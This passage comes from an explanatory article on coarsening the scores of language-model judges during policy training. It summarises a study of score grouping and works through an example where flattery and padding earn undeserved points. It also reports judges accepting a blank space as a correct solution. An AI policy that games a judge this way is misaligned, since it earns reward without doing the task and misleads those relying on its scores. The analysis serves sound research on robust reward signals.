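Across 24 such comparisons on three benchmarks, Viswanathan and colleagues count 10 clear improvements and no significant losses. With only three runs each, that is a loose standard. The fall from 51.6% to 33.4% counts as insignificant because one failed run made the average very uncertain. Grouping helped most with ArmoRM, whose raw scores had badly damaged the policy, and did little for Skywork V1, whose raw scores already worked well.

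This is still some of the best evidence on coarseness in text judging, because the benchmarks have answers that can be checked without another judge. Grouping reduced the number of prompts processed per minute by about 13%. All the training runs used one small base model and one training method.

### How a coarse score differs from a coarse input

In the invoice example, the judge gave the full texts scores of 8, 10 and 4. If it treated differences of up to 3 points as ties, the two correct answers would tie and the wrong one would rank below them. Flattery would then give no advantage, but the reversed sign would still lower an answer's rank. The summary made all three answers equal because it removed the sign.

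The coarse score works here only because the undeserved points are fewer than the points for correct code. If flattery and padding were worth 7 points, the flattering correct answer would score 15 and be the only one in the top group. The wrong answer would score 9 and tie with the plain correct one, which scores 8. Coarse scores also give a policy no credit for real improvements smaller than the tolerance, which could slow its progress once most of its answers are good.

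Coarse scores don't help when an exploit earns full marks. Zhao and colleagues tested judges that could reply only yes or no, the coarsest possible score, and many still accepted a blank space as a correct solution.
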